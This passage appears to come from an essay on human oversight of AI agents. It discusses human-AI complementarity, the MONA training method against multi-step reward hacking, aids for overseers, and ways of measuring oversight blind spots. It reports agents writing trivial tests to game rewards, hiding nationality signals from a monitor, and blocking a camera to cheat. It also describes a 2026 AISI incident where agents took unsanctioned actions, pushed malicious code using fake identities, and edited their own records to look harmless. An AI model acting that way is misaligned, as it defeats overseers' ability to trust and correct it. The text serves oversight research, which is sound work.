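Another way to combine people and AI is to divide the cases between them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and human raters check the accuracy of the same 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

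This worked much less well on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. People therefore correctly answered about 29 per cent of the questions the model got wrong and about 60 per cent of those it got right.

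Someone who always knew whom to trust could have reached 77.8 per cent. Dividing the questions by confidence reached 69.3 per cent, a gain that was not statistically significant. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Yet these were also the questions where people and the model tended to catch different things. People were better at detecting attempts to manipulate a user and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. An organisation could investigate whenever either raises an alarm. It wouldn't need to know which to trust, but it would get more false alarms. The participants weren't experts and the model was a small one, so the overlap in what they catch could be quite different for a security engineer working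 with a current model.

### Should people judge the plan or the results?

A person who judges an action beforehand can't see its results. Someone can review the results later, but she may see only what the system has arranged for her to see. Combining the two kinds of judgment in training is difficult. For example, if developers reward the clinic's agent each month for having few complaints, it could learn to stop telling patients where to find the complaints form, because that would reduce the number of complaints.

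Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it by crediting each step with the rewards that come later:

value of a step in ordinary training = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

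value of a step in MONA = reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what the step actually leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. An agent that hid the complaints form would not be rewarded for the quiet month that followed, but only if the doctor thought hiding the form was a good idea in itself.

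Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate, more thorough set of tests.

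In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

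The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents with ordinary training learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. Using data released by the MONA team, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while a MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

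These results seem to conflict with the shopping experiments, where feedback after the outcome made a chatbot more honest. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. When they based approval of the rewritten loan application on what a fixed copy of the model then decided, the hidden signals about nationality came back. The findings can both be right, because letting people see the outcome stops a chatbot from benefiting from a false promise but gives an agent that acts over many steps a reason to arrange the outcomes they see.

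MONA depends on human foresight. If the doctor doesn't know about a drug's side effect, she will approve the order that causes it. She may also reject a good idea she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It once made a brilliant move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it.

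Judging an agent's steps does not worsen its results if the best actions always score higher than worse ones. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that an agent trained on step scores will always act in the way that leads to the best outcome only if the scores meet this condition, which few human overseers could guarantee.

MONA also doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Developers would often have to replace the overseer with a model of her approval, and that model may be inaccurate. In Heath's small trial of this, the best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have lacked the skill to cheat.

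Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct their cheating. A developer could combine both kinds of judgement by training on approval given in advance and keeping outcome audits out of the reward. If an audit found that a drug had harmed patients, the overseers would learn to refuse it, but the agent would never be rewarded for making an audit look good. Neither set of experiments tested this arrangement.

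### The AI Security Institute incident

An incident in July 2026 shows several forms of oversight working on the same agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters so that it could measure what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

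In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

| What caught the agents | Form of oversight | When |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer of the project refused the code | Action veto, by an outsider | Before the code entered the project |
| AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers | Automated monitoring of results | 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began |
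| AISI scanned and read the records of all 122 runs | Outcome audit | Over the following hours and days |

AISI itself was not using a veto, and nobody was watching the agents live. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

These checks worked well together because they relied on different information. The maintainer could judge the proposed code but couldn't see the run behind it. The alert showed strange traffic but not its purpose, and staff had to read the agent's records to discover the code. The full review then found unsanctioned actions in other runs. AISI's own records also helped, because when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A person who relied on the public page could have been misled.

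The incident doesn't show how reliable this combination is. The agent triggered the alert by using a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and an agent that hadn't used one might have carried on for longer. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour, so the full number of incidents is unknown.

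Outside experts mostly criticised the lack of live monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, which would move its oversight from audit towards veto, so that it no longer relies on a stranger to refuse.

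### Aids for overseers

Critiques written by AI mostly help an overseer notice what is already in front of her, while some other aids show her facts she didn't have. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to point out mistakes in code. The model caught far more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but it also invented bugs. Reviewers who worked with the model wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers alone, with fewer invented problems than the model alone.

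McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers that a rater had called flawless. People who read a critique found a serious problem in 24 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for a second rater without one. The comparison overstates how much the critic helped, because the people given critiques saw only answers in which it had already reported a problem.

Later work shows that the form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotations, it helped them where it was right without hurting them where it was wrong, and combined accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. The search results and quotations do give raters new information, though they could have searched for it themselves. The benefit disappeared as raters gained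 practice, and by then the versions that showed more of the assistant's own judgement were making them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues had a similar result when they showed people the model's two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not rise significantly on those it had got wrong. Another aid split each task into smaller questions, which hid what people needed to judge. A conversation in which an assistant might be deceiving someone about gardening became questions about gardening, so nobody had to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People got no better at detecting deception.

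An aid can also make overseers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four reviewers the same AI critique of a research paper, and they scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement. But if sharing an aid does have this effect, the clinic's two doctors could each catch more harmful orders while the ones they still missed overlapped more.

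Reviewing a plan lets a person see more, but she may still need help to notice a missing step. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked plans and drafts written by an AI. Those prompted to think about the AI's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether there were errors. A plan also can't show ideas the agent has later. In the AISI runs, deception emerged as agents looked for new ways to complete a difficult task, so a plan approved at the start might not have mentioned it.

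Delayed ratings add the most to the range of harms that oversight can detect, because they can include harm that didn't exist when the person first approved. If the clinic asked patients about their tablets after six months, it could learn of side effects that no critique of the original order would have found. It would still miss any that patients hadn't noticed or hadn't connected with the tablets.

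### How to measure a blind spot

The clinic can't measure a blind spot by counting what its overseers catch, and comparing two overseers doesn't fully solve the problem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. An auditor could do the same with two checks:

estimated total = (number the first caught × number the second caught) / number both caught

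For the Claude Code test, this gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. Since the two checks caught 943 between them, the auditor would conclude that 35 had got past both, when the true number was 110. The method assumes that the checks miss commands independently, so it underestimates the total when they share a weakness. In real work, nobody knows the true total, which would reveal the mistake.

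In a seeded test, the testers plant the harms, so they know the total. A good test also includes harmless cases and varies the conditions. Suppose the clinic gives its doctor 300 mock orders. A hundred have a wrong dose, a hundred are dangerous because of a kidney result that isn't in the file, and a hundred are safe. She refuses 70 of the wrong doses, 5 of the kidney cases and 5 of the safe orders. With twice as much time, she refuses 90, 5 and 5. The extra time helped her catch wrong doses, so her misses there were mostly lapses. But she refuses the kidney cases at the same rate as the safe orders, with or without the extra time, as we would expect from a blind spot.

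Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid people to hide bugs and check that an AI critic sometimes missed each one. These planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious than a comparison set of natural bugs. But raters had already caught all the natural bugs in that set, so those bugs were probably easier to spot than average. The true catch rate for natural bugs could therefore differ from the rate measured on either set.

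Developers may also improve a check only on the examples they have seen. To guard against this, Apollo Research shared some of its attacks on auto mode with Anthropic and kept others back. Among the attacks kept back, the strengthened version of auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond the shared attacks, though the miss rate on invented attacks is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary use.

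Nobody can plant a harm they haven't thought of. The clinic also can't plant a real case of dependence to see whether the doctor prevents it. It can give her a mock file with early warning signs, but only if someone already knows what those signs are.

Long follow-up can reveal harms that nobody predicted. Suppose the clinic follows 2,000 approved renewals for a year and finds that 40 patients came to harm. It could then mix their original files with those of 40 similar patients who stayed well, and ask a doctor who doesn't know the outcomes to pick out the patients who were harmed. If she picks 30 of the 40 and few of the others, the signs were in the files and the first reviewer missed them. If she does no better than chance, the files probably contained no warning signs, or none that doctors yet knew how to recognize.

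Follow-up misses harms that take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait, and harms to patients whom the clinic can't trace. By the time the clinic has five years of results, it will probably have replaced the agent several times, and the findings may not apply to the current one. Waiting for results is also the wrong choice when a harm is already plausible and serious enough to prevent.

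The clinic could also leave the renewals of a random half of its patients to nurses. Comparing the two groups can reveal harms of omission, such as harm from calls the agent never made. It can also reveal unexpected harms, as long as the clinic measures something broad enough to include them, such as nights in hospital or patients' own accounts of their health. The method soon becomes impractical for rare harms, because detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 patients would take about 235,000 people in each group.

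The comparison is also unreliable when the system affects both groups. If the agent's muddled orders tie up the town's only pharmacist, patients whose renewals go through a nurse will wait as well, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm. Assigning whole towns, rather than individual patients, to the agent or the nurse would help. But when nearly everyone uses the same few chatbots, it may be impossible to find a group whose schools, employers and friends are unaffected.

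None of these methods suits a harm so large that it must not happen even once. Testers can simulate the harm, as AISI did with its mock networks, but the simulation has to be realistic enough to show how an agent would behave. AISI gave its agents internet access partly to make the test realistic, and this let them reach people outside it.
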